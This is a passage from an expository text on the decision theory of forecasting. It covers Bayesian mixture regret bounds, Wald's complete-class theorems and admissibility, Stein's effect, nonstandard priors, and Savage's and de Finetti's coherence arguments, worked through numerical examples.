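*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any component i by at most log(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the component's prior weight, however long the series. With N equally weighted forecasters, the excess over the best one is at most log N. For ten forecasters, that is 2.3 nats in total, or about 0.006 nats a day over a year.

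Suppose the company mixes three fixed Poisson forecasts, with rates of 1, 2 and 4 calls a day. On the counts 1, 0 and 3, their total losses are 4.79, 5.02 and 8.25 nats. The equal-weight mixture loses 5.29, which is 0.50 more than the best component and within the limit of log 3, or 1.10. The mixture's next forecast averages the three distributions, with weights proportional to the probability each gave to the data so far. These weights are now 0.55, 0.44 and 0.02.

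This is Bayes' formula, but the proof did not assume that any component is true, or even that the data are random. The bound would hold even if an opponent who knew the algorithm chose the outcomes. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) describes such an algorithm as virtually identical to the Bayes rule, except that the experts need not follow any prediction strategy. The forecaster can then use the weights to set how much loss to risk on each component. If a component has a weight of one in a million, the mixture can never lose more than a millionth of its starting weight on it. If that component turns out best, the mixture's total loss exceeds the component's by at most 13.8 nats.

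The bound only compares the mixture with its best component. If the crew's calls come in bursts that no Poisson model allows for, the mixture will do nearly as well as the best Poisson model, but both may predict poorly. The bound also gets weaker as the list gets longer, and it gives no limit for a continuous prior, where each single value of θ has zero weight. For that case, *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022) bounds the total loss on any data sequence by minus the logarithm of the prior average of exp(−loss), so the Bayesian forecaster does well if the prior gives sizeable weight to parameter values that predict well.

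After ten identical binary outcomes, a forecaster who used (S + 1/2)/(n + 1) from the first day has a total log loss of 1.74 nats, compared with zero for the best fixed probability in hindsight, which is 1.

### One distribution for every other loss

Posterior expected loss depends on the data, the prior and the model only through the predictive distribution, so a user who has that distribution can find the Bayes forecast for any loss without going back to the data. If a company had published only the crew's mean, users could not have worked out the median or the linex forecast from it.

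The user can even choose the loss after seeing the data. Suppose the company sees its three counts, worries about the busy third day, and then decides that a missed call costs three times as much as an idle engineer. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) proves that this does no harm to a Bayesian, and notes that the result was already known. The earlier proof minimised Bayes risk one data set at a time, so it still works if each data set has its own loss. The result holds for every way of picking the loss from the data, even one chosen to make the Bayesian do badly.

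Classical hypothesis testing has no such freedom. A researcher who plans to reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time loses that guarantee if they change the threshold after seeing the result. But Chugg and colleagues see a serious drawback in the Bayesian approach, which provides no error guarantee that holds without a prior.

The proof requires that whoever chooses the loss has no information beyond the data. If the manager raises the penalty for a missed call because of a new storm warning, the new loss reflects information about tomorrow that the predictive distribution lacks. The forecaster then has to update the probabilities as well as the loss.

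For some losses, but not all, acting on a nearly correct distribution is nearly as good as acting on the correct one. If a loss always lies between 0 and 1, acting on q instead of p when outcomes follow p raises the expected loss by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the crew's plug-in, that sum is 0.12. A small Kullback-Leibler divergence forces the sum to be small, so a forecast whose expected log loss is close to the minimum is also nearly as good as p for any bounded loss. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, proves a long-run version of this result for Bayesian mixtures whose components include the true process. If the total loss of a forecaster who knew the true process stays bounded, so does the mixture's. If that forecaster's total grows without limit, the ratio of the two totals tends to 1.

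Unbounded losses offer no such protection. The plug-in's log loss was only 0.013 nats worse, but acting on the plug-in raised the crew's expected linex loss, with a = −1, by about a fifth. Users with such losses depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a forecaster can be badly wrong for years before this shows in the average log loss.

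## What complete-class theorems prove about Bayesian forecasts

The argument so far has taken a prior as given. In the 1940s Abraham Wald asked what a forecaster can do without naming one. Such a forecaster can't average a rule's risk over the parameter, but can still discard any rule that another rule dominates. Wald showed that, under conditions that matter a good deal, the remaining rules are the Bayes rules. Under those conditions, someone who avoids dominated rules forecasts as if they had a prior.

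This sceptic already has reason to discard some popular rules, because Aitchison's plug-in density, the sample mean under linex loss and the observed frequency under log loss are all dominated.

### Two coins and one toss

A coin lands heads with probability 0.25 or 0.75, and the forecaster doesn't know which. After seeing one toss, the forecaster states a probability that the next will land heads. The loss is the squared difference between that forecast and the true probability. Scoring the forecast against the next toss itself would add 0.1875 to every risk and leave the comparisons unchanged. A rule specifies one forecast after heads and one after tails, and it has two risks, which are its expected losses under the two possible probabilities.

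| Rule | Forecast after heads | Forecast after tails | Risk if 0.75 | Risk if 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better-fitting coin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Bayes, even prior | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.0469 | 0.0469 |
| Bayes, prior 75% on the 0.75 coin | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0175 | 0.0975 |
| Always 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.25 or 0.75, and we forecast that probability after one toss, under squared error. Picking the better-fitting coin is wrong a quarter of the time, and the forecast is then off by 0.5, so the risk is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625. Always forecasting 0.5 ignores the toss and has the same risk. The Bayes rule with an even prior gives the 0.75 coin a posterior probability of 3/4 after heads, which makes the forecast 0.625. This rule has lower risk than the other two whichever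 coin is in use, so both are inadmissible. Always forecasting 0.75 is admissible because no other rule has zero risk when the 0.75 coin is in use.

### From a line to a prior

Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk under the 0.75 coin on the horizontal axis and its risk under the 0.25 coin on the vertical axis. Good rules lie towards the lower left. The forecaster may also choose between two rules at random, which gives a point on the line segment between them. The set of all these points, called the risk set, is therefore convex, with no dents or holes.

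A rule is admissible if no other point in the risk set lies directly below its point, directly to the left, or both below and to the left. The admissible rules form the lower-left edge of the risk set. Here the edge is a curve from (0, 0.25) through (0.0175, 0.0975), (0.0469, 0.0469) and (0.0975, 0.0175) to (0.25, 0).

Take any point on this edge. The region below it and to its left contains no rules. That region and the risk set are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through the point separates them. We can write the line as

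w × (risk if 0.75) + (1 − w) × (risk if 0.25) = constant

Neither weight can be negative, because the empty region extends without limit to the left and downwards, and a line with a negative weight would cut through it. We can therefore treat w as the prior probability of the 0.75 coin, which makes the left-hand side the Bayes risk under that prior. Every rule lies on the line or on the side away from the empty region, so no rule has a smaller Bayes risk under this prior than the rule we started with.

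At (0.0469, 0.0469) the line has slope −1, so w = 1/2. At (0.0175, 0.0975) the slope is −3, so w = 3/4. At (0, 0.25) the line is vertical, so w = 1. The forecaster has expressed no beliefs about the coin, but each admissible rule corresponds to a prior. The same argument works for more than two possible states, with a plane or hyperplane in place of the line.

### The theorem for finitely many states

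If the parameter has finitely many possible values and all risks are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Conversely, as shown earlier, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every parameter value positive weight.

These two statements don't guarantee that the sceptic loses nothing by keeping only the admissible rules. That requires every dominated rule to be dominated by an admissible one, which can fail if the risk set doesn't include its edge. This happens if the truth is 2 and, as in an earlier example, only forecasts strictly greater than 2 are allowed. Every rule is then dominated, so a forecaster who discards the dominated rules has none left. The usual remedy is to assume that the set of rules is compact, so that sequences of rules have limits within the set, and that risk can't jump upwards in the limit. Polson and Zantedeschi make these assumptions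 in their version of the geometry. The admissible rules then form a complete class, and no smaller class is complete.

Wald also covered infinitely many parameter values. The main result of Wald (1947), *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, is that for any rule outside the Bayes class, some Bayes rule has equal or lower risk at every parameter value. Wald described the conditions as weak. Duanmu and Roy (2021), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, list them: a compact set of parameter values, a compact set of actions, continuous losses and densities, and a unique Bayes solution for every prior. The repair crew's problem fails the first condition because the call rate can be any positive number.

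### Admissible rules that no prior explains

The common summary of these results, "admissible if and only if Bayes", is wrong in both directions. In the urn example, another rule dominated a Bayes rule for a prior that put all its probability on one urn. An admissible rule can fail to be Bayes only when there are infinitely many parameter values.

If an event's probability could be any number above 0 and up to 1, always forecasting zero is not Bayes under squared error for any prior. Any prior on those probabilities has a positive mean, so every Bayes forecast is above zero. Duanmu and Roy give this example in a slightly different form.

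It is nevertheless admissible. Suppose another rule, after one trial, forecasts f₀ if the event did not occur and f₁ if it did. To dominate the zero forecast, it needs

(1 − p)(p − f₀)² + p(p − f₁)² ≤ p²

for every p. As p shrinks towards zero the left-hand side approaches f₀², so f₀ must be zero. The condition then reduces to |p − f₁| ≤ p, which means f₁ can be at most 2p. This has to hold for every positive p, so f₁ is zero too, and the supposed better rule is the same rule.

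A more familiar example is the sample mean of normal observations, which is admissible under squared error when there is one unknown mean. It is not Bayes for any proper prior, because a proper prior always pulls the estimate slightly away from the sample mean. Statisticians have therefore had to widen the meaning of "Bayes" when there are infinitely many parameter values. Duanmu and Roy survey the main results.

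| Conditions | Every admissible rule is | Due to |
|---|---|---|
| Compact parameter set, continuous risks | a Bayes rule | Wald and later authors |
| Strictly convex loss that grows without limit, densities positive everywhere | a limit of Bayes rules | Wald, Le Cam, Brown |
| A similar loss and an exponential family, such as the normal or Poisson | a generalised Bayes rule | Sacks, Stone, Brown, Berger and Srinivasan |
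| Bounded loss | Bayes for a finitely additive prior | Heath and Sudderth |

A finitely additive prior obeys the addition rule for finite collections of events but not for infinite ones. It can, for example, spread probability evenly over all whole numbers.

The converses do not hold, so a forecaster can't assume that a generalised Bayes rule is admissible. Duanmu and Roy give the example of estimating the variance of a normal distribution with unknown mean from n observations. The loss is r − log r − 1, where r is the ratio of the estimate to the true variance. Let S be the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean. The prior weight 1/σ² on the standard deviation σ gives the estimate S/n, and the weight 1/σ gives S/(n − 1). Both estimates are generalised Bayes, but the risk of S/n is higher by log(n/(n − 1)) − 1/n, whatever the true mean and variance. The difference is 0.19 with two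 observations and 0.02 with five.

### Normal forecasts under log loss

Most of these theorems are about estimating a parameter, but Brown and colleagues proved one for density forecasts. In their setting, the data are p normal measurements with unknown means and a known variance, and the task is to forecast p new measurements with the same means and their own known variance. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in Aitchison's comparison. Under this loss, the generalised Bayes rules form a complete class, so every admissible density forecast comes from Bayes' formula with some prior, perhaps one with infinite total weight.

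The proof begins by narrowing the set of forecasts. The true density never exceeds a known peak, so if a forecast exceeds it somewhere, cutting the forecast down to the peak there and scaling it up everywhere else reduces the loss for every possible set of means. The remaining forecasts, together with their limits, form a compact set, as Wald's argument needs.

Randomised forecasts are the next to go. Log loss is strictly convex, so averaging several densities beats picking one of them at random.

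Brown and colleagues then use an earlier theorem to show that any admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules whose priors each give weight to finitely many sets of means. These priors may have no limit themselves. For instance, as the variance of a normal prior grows, the probability it gives to any bounded region goes to zero. Brown and colleagues therefore rescale each prior so that the total probability it gives to data within distance 1 of the origin is one. The rescaling cancels in Bayes' formula, so the forecasts stay the same, but the rescaled priors have a limit, whose total weight may be infinite. The last step is to show that the forecasts converge to the forecast made from this limiting prior. Otherwise, the admissible rule would give zero probability to a region where outcomes can fall, and its risk would be infinite.

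The theorem doesn't imply that every generalised Bayes forecast is admissible. The flat prior's forecast, for example, is admissible only when there are one or two means.

### Why three means differ from two

Blyth's method is the standard tool for proving that a generalised Bayes rule is admissible. If some rule dominates the candidate, then forecasting the average of the two densities is strictly better than the candidate for every set of means, because log loss is strictly convex. Risks vary continuously with the means, so the improvement is at least some fixed ε > 0 throughout the ball of radius 1 around the origin. Under any prior that gives this ball a weight of one and has finite total weight, however large, the candidate's Bayes risk is at least ε above the minimum. So the candidate is admissible if there is a sequence of such priors for which its excess Bayes risk shrinks to zero.

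To apply this to the flat-prior forecast, we can use normal priors centred at the origin with standard deviation K and set both variances to 1. The excess Bayes risk for p means is then (p/2) log[(K² + 1)/(K² + ½)], or roughly p/(4K²). Dividing this by the probability that the prior gives to the ball makes the results comparable across values of K.

| Prior standard deviation K | Excess per unit of weight, one mean | Two means | Three means |
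|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 1.00 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.0031 | 1.00 | 282 |
| 1,000 | 0.00031 | 1.00 | 2,820 |

With one mean, the excess goes to zero, so the flat-prior forecast is admissible. A wider prior brings the Bayes forecast closer to the flat-prior forecast, but it also puts less weight on the ball. That weight shrinks like 1/K with one mean, 1/K² with two and 1/K³ with three. With two means the two effects cancel, so normal priors don't show whether the flat-prior forecast is admissible.

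Brown and colleagues use a prior that tapers more gently. It is flat out to distance 1, then falls off with distance r as (1 − log r / log n)², reaching zero at r = n. For two means, the excess per unit of weight on the ball is at most 2/log n, which is 0.29 when n is 1,000 and 0.14 when n is a million. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the flat-prior forecast is admissible for two means too. For three means, the corresponding bound never falls below 3, however gently the prior tapers off outside the ball.

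The method cannot work with three means, because a better forecast exists. Brown and colleagues credit Fumiyasu Komaki with proving in 2001 that, when the number of means p is at least 3, the prior weight 1/‖μ‖^(p−2) gives a forecast with lower risk than the flat prior's for every set of means. Here ‖μ‖ is the distance of the means from the origin. Brown and colleagues show that the forecast from Komaki's prior is admissible. With five or more means, some proper priors also beat the flat one.

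The same thing happens in estimation, where Charles Stein discovered it in 1956. Measurement errors tend to push a list of measurements away from any fixed point, so the squared distance from the origin is on average larger for p measurements than for their true means, by p times the variance. With three or more means, pulling the measurements towards the origin by a suitable amount reduces the expected total squared error, or risk, whatever the true means are. For ten means and a variance of 1, the raw measurements have a risk of 10. The rule that Willard James and Stein published in 1961 has a risk of 2 if all the true means are zero, and its risk stays below 10 however far from zero they are.

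Brown and colleagues give an exact formula linking density forecasts under log loss to estimates of the mean under squared error. A prior's advantage over the flat prior in log loss is a weighted average of its advantage in squared error over a range of noise levels. So if a prior's posterior mean has lower expected squared error than the raw measurements at every one of those noise levels, the prior also gives a better density forecast than the flat prior.

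For a company forecasting ten unrelated quantities, the guarantee covers only the total loss, so the forecast for a single quantity far from the chosen point can get worse. The improvement is also small unless the means lie near that point, and the theorem doesn't specify which point to choose.

### New models in 2026

Komaki (2026), in *Bayesian Prediction in Gamma Models*, uses Blyth's method to prove that a generalised Bayes forecast is admissible for Gamma distributions with any known shape and an unknown scale. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, is the case with shape 1. If a forecaster has seen one waiting time x and must give a density for the next, this forecast, which uses prior weight 1/β on the mean wait β, gives probability x/(x + t) to a wait longer than t. Its risk is 0.42 nats whatever the true mean.

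The plug-in forecasts, which use an exponential density with mean x or a fixed multiple of x, have infinite risk because the observed wait x may be very close to zero. Even always using an exponential density with a mean of 10 days, regardless of the data, dominates all of them. That constant forecast also has lower risk than the Bayesian one, but only if the true mean is between about 3.4 and 22 days.

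Takanashi and McAlinn studied models in which the parameter shifts the whole distribution. They use the flat-prior forecast to define a random walk that starts at the observation and draws each new position from the forecast based on the current one. They conclude that the forecast is admissible if the walk keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its starting point, and inadmissible if it eventually leaves for good. For distributions with finite variance, as in the normal case, the forecast is admissible in one or two dimensions but not in three or more. For the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the forecast is admissible only in one dimension. With still heavier tails, it is inadmissible even in one dimension.

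Their derivation relies on a formula for excess Bayes risk that they present as exact, but it is not exact in at least one case. With one normal observation, a standard normal prior and both variances equal to 1, the formula gives 0.125, while the true excess is 0.144. The results for the normal case still hold because Brown and colleagues proved them another way, but the results for heavy tails are less secure.

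### Priors with infinitesimal weights

These theorems link admissible rules to Bayes rules under conditions that complicated models may not meet. Duanmu and Roy removed the conditions by using nonstandard analysis, which enlarges the real number system while keeping the usual rules of arithmetic. It adds infinite numbers and infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. A prior can then have an infinite standard deviation, or give a parameter value an infinitesimal probability.

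Duanmu and Roy's theorem is about extended admissibility, a weaker property than admissibility. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule beats it by some fixed positive amount at every parameter value. They proved that, among rules with finite risk, a rule is extended admissible exactly when its Bayes risk under some nonstandard prior is within an infinitesimal of the minimum. They needed no conditions on the model or the loss. The proof places all the ordinary parameter values inside a set that is infinite but obeys the rules for finite sets, then repeats the separating-line argument from the two-coin example.

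For example, suppose p normal means have a normal prior with infinite standard deviation K. The Bayes estimate multiplies the data by K²/(K² + 1), which differs from 1 by an infinitesimal. The Bayes risk of the raw measurements exceeds the minimum by only p/(K² + 1), which is also infinitesimal, so they are extended admissible for any p. But with three or more means they are dominated (Stein's effect), so extended admissibility is too weak to rule out dominated estimators.

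*Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) characterises admissibility itself. Informally, a rule is admissible if and only if it has the smallest Bayes risk among the ordinary rules under a prior that gives every ordinary parameter value positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. This is the accurate version of the shorthand that admissible rules are Bayes. It covers even a forecaster who always forecasts zero, for whom a suitable prior puts almost all its weight on an infinitesimal probability of the event and far smaller weight on each ordinary probability.

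A nonstandard version of Blyth's method is also complete, meaning that it can in principle prove admissibility for every admissible rule. Duanmu and colleagues used it to show that the Graybill-Deal estimator, which combines two samples that share a mean but have unknown variances, is admissible within a class of unbiased estimators.

The results also reach models without a fixed list of parameters. Suppose the forecast is the whole cumulative distribution of the next observation and the loss is a weighted squared error. Duanmu and Roy show that simply reporting the distribution of past observations is admissible. Their prior acts like θ extra observations, so the Bayes forecast is

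(θ × prior distribution + n × observed distribution) / (θ + n)

If θ is infinitesimal, this is practically the observed distribution. Under log loss, by contrast, the observed frequency had infinite risk.

These results are of limited use in practical forecasting because the general proofs show that a suitable prior exists without constructing it. They do resolve the worry about fragility, and they also apply to people who choose rules by their worst case. A minimax rule is always extended admissible, so it comes within an infinitesimal of being Bayes under some nonstandard prior.

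### Foolish rules also survive

Always forecasting 0.75 in the two-coin problem is admissible, as is the earlier rule of forecasting two calls every day. Komaki calls constant estimators "trivially admissible". We therefore can't use the theorems to tell a forecaster who learns from data from one who ignores it.

A dominated rule can be a better choice than an admissible one. Picking the better-fitting coin is dominated, but it has a lower Bayes risk than always forecasting 0.75 for anyone who gives the 0.75 coin a probability below 75%. If a rule is dominated, that is a reason to switch to a rule that dominates it, but not to just any admissible rule.

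Defenders of the theorems can reply that admissibility was meant only as a minimum requirement, and that a forecaster can add others. One is that the prior should give every state positive weight, which excludes the constant forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75. Another is that the rule should have the lowest worst-case risk. In the coin problem this selects the even-prior rule, because its risk is 0.0469 under both coins and any other rule does worse under at least one of them. But this second requirement is a choice about how cautious to be, and the sceptic can reject it.

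### The prior depends on the loss and the sample size

The prior obtained from the separating line need not describe anyone's beliefs. Suppose a rule forecasts 0.625 after heads and 0.375 after tails, and errors matter three times as much when the coin's probability of heads is 0.75. The rule is still admissible, but its risk is now 0.141 for that coin and 0.047 for the other. This changes the slope of the separating line, and the prior on the 0.75 coin drops from 50% to 25%. The argument only determines the product of the prior and the weight in the loss, which is also a problem for attempts to derive priors from axioms.

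Sample size can have a similar effect. Let the probability of heads be anything from 0 to 1, and let the forecaster see S heads in n tosses. Under the same squared-distance loss, the rule with the lowest worst-case risk forecasts

(S + √n/2) / (n + √n)

Under squared error, the minimax estimator of a coin's probability of heads from n tosses has risk 1/[4(1 + √n)²], whatever the true probability. It is the Bayes rule for a Beta prior whose two parameters both equal √n/2. This prior is uniform for 4 tosses but concentrated around one half for 100. A forecaster's prior opinion of a coin should not depend on how many tosses are planned, but Wald's theorem allows it to, because the theorem applies separately to each sample size. Requiring a single prior for all sample sizes would rule this out, but that requirement needs a justification from outside the theorem.

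The theorems also don't single out a particular prior, though risk calculations can narrow the choice. A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution on its weights, which induces a prior on its outputs. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) uses the prior induced by normally distributed weights of fixed scale to estimate a list of normal means under squared error. Because this prior is proper, the resulting rule is admissible. But for three or more means the rule is not minimax, so its worst-case risk is higher than that of using the raw measurements as estimates. The prior's tails are too thin, so the rule pulls distant measurements too strongly towards zero. Deeper networks give priors with heavier tails, but the tails are still too thin at any fixed depth.

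Coulson and Wells then put a further prior on the scale of the network's output. With five or more means, the new rule is admissible and minimax, and the minimax result also holds for density forecasts under Kullback-Leibler loss. These results help in choosing the tails of a prior, but they don't show where to centre it, which matters most when data are scarce.

### Other standards have their own admissible rules

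Admissibility compares rules by average loss, but some forecasters need a different guarantee. Polson and Zantedeschi compare four standards, each of which defines differently what it means for a procedure to be unimprovable. They show that no standard implies another by constructing, for every ordered pair, a predictive system that meets the first and fails the second.

A set of plausible outcomes has 90% coverage if it contains the next outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever process produced the data. A 90% Bayesian prediction interval may not have 90% coverage at every value of the parameter. With one normal observation of variance 1 and a standard normal prior on its mean, the 90% interval contains the next observation 93% of the time if the true mean is 0, but only about half the time if the true mean is 4. Its coverage averaged over the prior is 90%.

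Conformal prediction achieves coverage by counting ranks. Suppose 19 past observations and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, and there are no ties. The next one then has a 1/20 chance of being the largest and a 1/20 chance of being the smallest, so it falls within the range of the 19 past values with probability 90%. This calculation doesn't use a prior or minimise an expected loss.

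Another standard is error control at any stopping time. Suppose a manager wants to test the rival forecaster's claim that the repair crew's rate is exactly 2 calls a day, and to be able to stop on any day. The ratio of the company's marginal likelihood to the rival's starts at 1 and is 0.74 after the three observed days. If the rate is 2, this ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected value tomorrow, given the data so far, is its value today. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the manager watches. For a single hypothesised value, the processes that give this kind of guarantee and cannot be improved are exactly the nonnegative martingales, as Polson and Zantedeschi note. The guarantee holds for any prior the company fixes in advance, including a bad one, so it is not evidence that the company's forecasts are good.

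Their fourth standard, for long series of forecasts, requires the average risk over time to approach the lowest attainable for each parameter value.

Polson and Zantedeschi propose treating the required guarantee as a constraint and minimising Bayes risk among the procedures that satisfy it, rather than concluding that the standards conflict in practice. For example, a hospital that must guarantee 90% coverage for its forecasts of blood demand could choose, among the methods that achieve this, the one whose intervals are narrowest on average under its prior.

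## What Savage's axioms and coherence arguments add

Complete-class theorems attach a prior to each good forecasting rule, but that prior is a weight computed from a supporting line, and it changes when the loss changes. Interpreting it as a degree of belief requires another argument. Leonard Savage gave one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he showed that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Bruno de Finetti instead showed that forecasts that break the rules of probability have a larger loss than some other forecasts whatever happens.

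John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived utilities from preferences between gambles, but they took the probabilities as known. Savage derived probabilities and utilities together, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) presents this joint derivation as the justification for subjective priors in Bayesian statistics.

### A forecast as an act

In Savage's framework, a state describes how things might turn out, a consequence is what then happens to the person choosing, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. For the repair company, a state can be a list of four counts, such as 1, 0 and 3 calls on the first three days and 2 calls tomorrow. Forecasting two calls is an act whose consequence is a well-staffed day in that state and three missed calls in a state with five calls tomorrow. A forecasting rule is also an act, since it fixes a forecast, and therefore a consequence,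 for every possible set of counts. These states, acts and consequences are all defined without the unobserved call rate θ.

The axioms concern the company's ranking of all acts, including ones it will never be offered. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, state them for acts with finitely many different consequences. In plain words:

1. The company can compare any two acts, and its preferences never run in a circle.
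2. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event occurs, those shared consequences don't affect which act it prefers. This is the usual reading of the sure-thing principle.
3. If it prefers one consequence to another, it also prefers to have the better one in place of the worse one on any event it considers possible. Its tastes do not reverse from state to state.
4. If it would rather stake a $100 prize on a quiet day than on a busy one, it would stake a $1,000 prize the same way. Its choice of bet therefore shows which event it thinks more likely.
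5. It prefers some consequence to some other.
6. If it strictly prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's consequence on any one of them would not reverse the preference.

Savage proved that if the company's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence such that the company always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique once the company fixes a zero and a unit. The probabilities are also unique, though their uniqueness depends on an important convention. The loss is minus the utility, so the company minimises expected loss.

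Suppose a device draws a number from 1 to 1,000, and the company sees no reason to prefer a bet on any one number to a bet on any other. If the company is indifferent between winning $100 when tomorrow brings no calls and winning $100 when the number is 262 or lower, its probability of no calls is 0.262. It can then measure losses in the same way. If it is indifferent between missing one call for certain and a 20% risk of missing three (and otherwise missing none), its loss from one missed call is a fifth of its loss from three.

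Savage's argument depends mostly on the sure-thing principle. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) note that Savage first offered it as an informal idea about dominance, and they show that his axioms 2 and 3 are each equivalent to a dominance condition. This makes Savage's starting point look a lot like Wald's, except that Savage compares acts state by state and Wald compares risks parameter by parameter.

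Axiom 6 is the most technical. It requires infinitely many states, and many authors doubt that a continuity condition of this kind has anything to do with rationality. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace it with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an endless sequence of separate, equally likely events. The second says that if improving an act on a whole event would take it from worse than a rival to better, then improving it on some part of that event makes the two equally good. Their version applies to some problems with finitely many states, such as the roll of a fair die.

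Savage added a seventh axiom to cover acts with infinitely many consequences, and Peter Fishburn later proved that utility must then be bounded. Squared error, linex loss and log loss are unbounded over an unlimited range of outcomes, so none of them can exactly describe the preferences of a company that accepts all seven axioms. Such a company must put a ceiling on its loss, which also removes the infinite expected losses that appeared under linex.

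### From preferences to posterior expected loss

Take two forecasting rules, d and d′, that differ only in what they forecast after counts of 1, 0 and 3. By the sure-thing principle, the company's choice between them depends only on states that begin with those counts. In the expected-loss calculation, the other states contribute equal amounts to both rules and cancel. For rule d this leaves the sum of P(x, y) L(d(x), y) over tomorrow's count y, where x stands for the data. Dividing by P(x), the probability of the data, doesn't change the comparison, and gives

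Σ [P(x, y) / P(x)] L(d(x), y) = Σ P(y | x) L(d(x), y) = ρ(d(x) | x)

This is the posterior expected loss, so Bayes' formula comes out of the ranking, with no separate assumption about how to learn.

However, these are the company's preferences before the data arrive. They determine which forecast it wants to make if the counts are 1, 0 and 3, but don't guarantee that it will still want to make that forecast on the third evening.

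Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) fills the gap by axiomatising expected utility and Bayesian updating together. Two conditions connect earlier and later preferences. Dynamic consistency is the agreement between plans and later choices discussed with Bayes risk. Consequentialism means that after learning the data, the company ignores what would have happened under other data. If a company's preferences satisfy both conditions for every event it might learn, it has probabilities and updates them by Bayes' formula. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating.

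Suppose the company's loss is absolute error and it plans to forecast one call after counts of 1, 0 and 3. When those counts occur, the three calls on the last day alarm it and it forecasts 3 instead. By its own earlier probabilities, this raises the expected loss from 1.02 to 1.77, so the company would have paid beforehand to bind itself to the plan. The argument doesn't apply if the company changes its forecast because it learned something it had never listed among the states, such as the closure of a competitor, since it then had no plan to keep to.

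*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) reserves the term "belief posterior" for conditional probabilities with this justification. Updates that replace the likelihood with a freely chosen loss generally lack it, unless the loss is a form of log loss.

### Forecasts that lose whatever happens

De Finetti's argument does not require a forecaster to rank all acts. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6. If they treat these as fair prices for tickets that each pay $1 if their event happens, they will pay $1.20 for both tickets and collect $1 whether or not it rains. Under squared error, their total loss is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whereas giving 0.5 to each would have produced a loss of 0.50, and both totals are the same whether or not it rains.

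A pair of forecasts, one for rain and one for no rain, can be plotted as a point in a plane. The perfect forecast is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the squared-error loss is the squared distance to the perfect forecast. Pairs that obey the rules of probability lie on the line joining these two points. The perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets this line at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces both squared distances by 0.02, the squared length of the perpendicular. In the same way, for any pair off the line there is a pair on it with a lower loss whether or not it rains.

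*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) distinguishes the two senses in which de Finetti called forecasts coherent: no finite set of fair contracts priced at the forecasts guarantees a loss, and no rival set of forecasts is sure to have a lower squared error. The two are equivalent for finitely many forecasts but can differ for infinitely many. Suppose someone thinks every whole number equally likely and so gives each one probability zero. At those prices they would sell a $1 ticket on every number for nothing and be certain to pay out $1. Their total squared error is 1 whichever number comes up, yet no rival always does better, because a rival that gives some numbers positive probability does worse on numbers far enough along the list, where its probabilities are close to zero. Savage's axioms allow such beliefs because they only require probabilities to add up over finitely many events.

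*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) extends the result from squared error to any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, applied to each of finitely many events and summed. If the forecasts are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total loss in every possible outcome. If they are coherent, no other set has an equal or lower total loss in every outcome. Under log loss, the forecaster with 0.6 and 0.6 loses 1.427 nats in total and the rival with 0.5 and 0.5 loses 1.386.

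The proof for coherent forecasts is short. If a different forecast did at least as well in every outcome, its expected loss under the forecaster's own probabilities would be no higher than that of the forecaster's report. This is impossible under a strictly proper rule, because the forecaster's report has a lower expected loss than any other.

Other mathematicians have since extended the theorem to continuous scores that are not sums over events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that this condition is necessary for the theorem to hold.

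### Planned updates

De Finetti also treated conditional forecasts, whose loss counts only if the condition occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to rain in the morning and 0.2 to rain in both the morning and the afternoon, but plans to forecast 0.8 for afternoon rain if the morning is wet. This violates Bayes' formula, which gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A rival gives the same two events probabilities of 0.42 and 0.294, and plans to forecast 0.294/0.42 = 0.7 if the morning is wet.

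| What happens | Forecaster's total squared error | Rival's total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Dry morning | 0.290 | 0.263 |
| Wet morning, dry afternoon | 0.930 | 0.913 |
| Wet morning, wet afternoon | 0.930 | 0.925 |

The rival has a lower loss in every case. The argument applies only to a forecaster who announces the plan, since otherwise there is no complete set of forecasts to compare. Someone who gives 0.5 and 0.2 in the evening and then, without a plan, says 0.8 at noon has broken no rule that applies to a single set of forecasts. To rule out that change, de Finetti's argument needs dynamic consistency as much as Savage's does.

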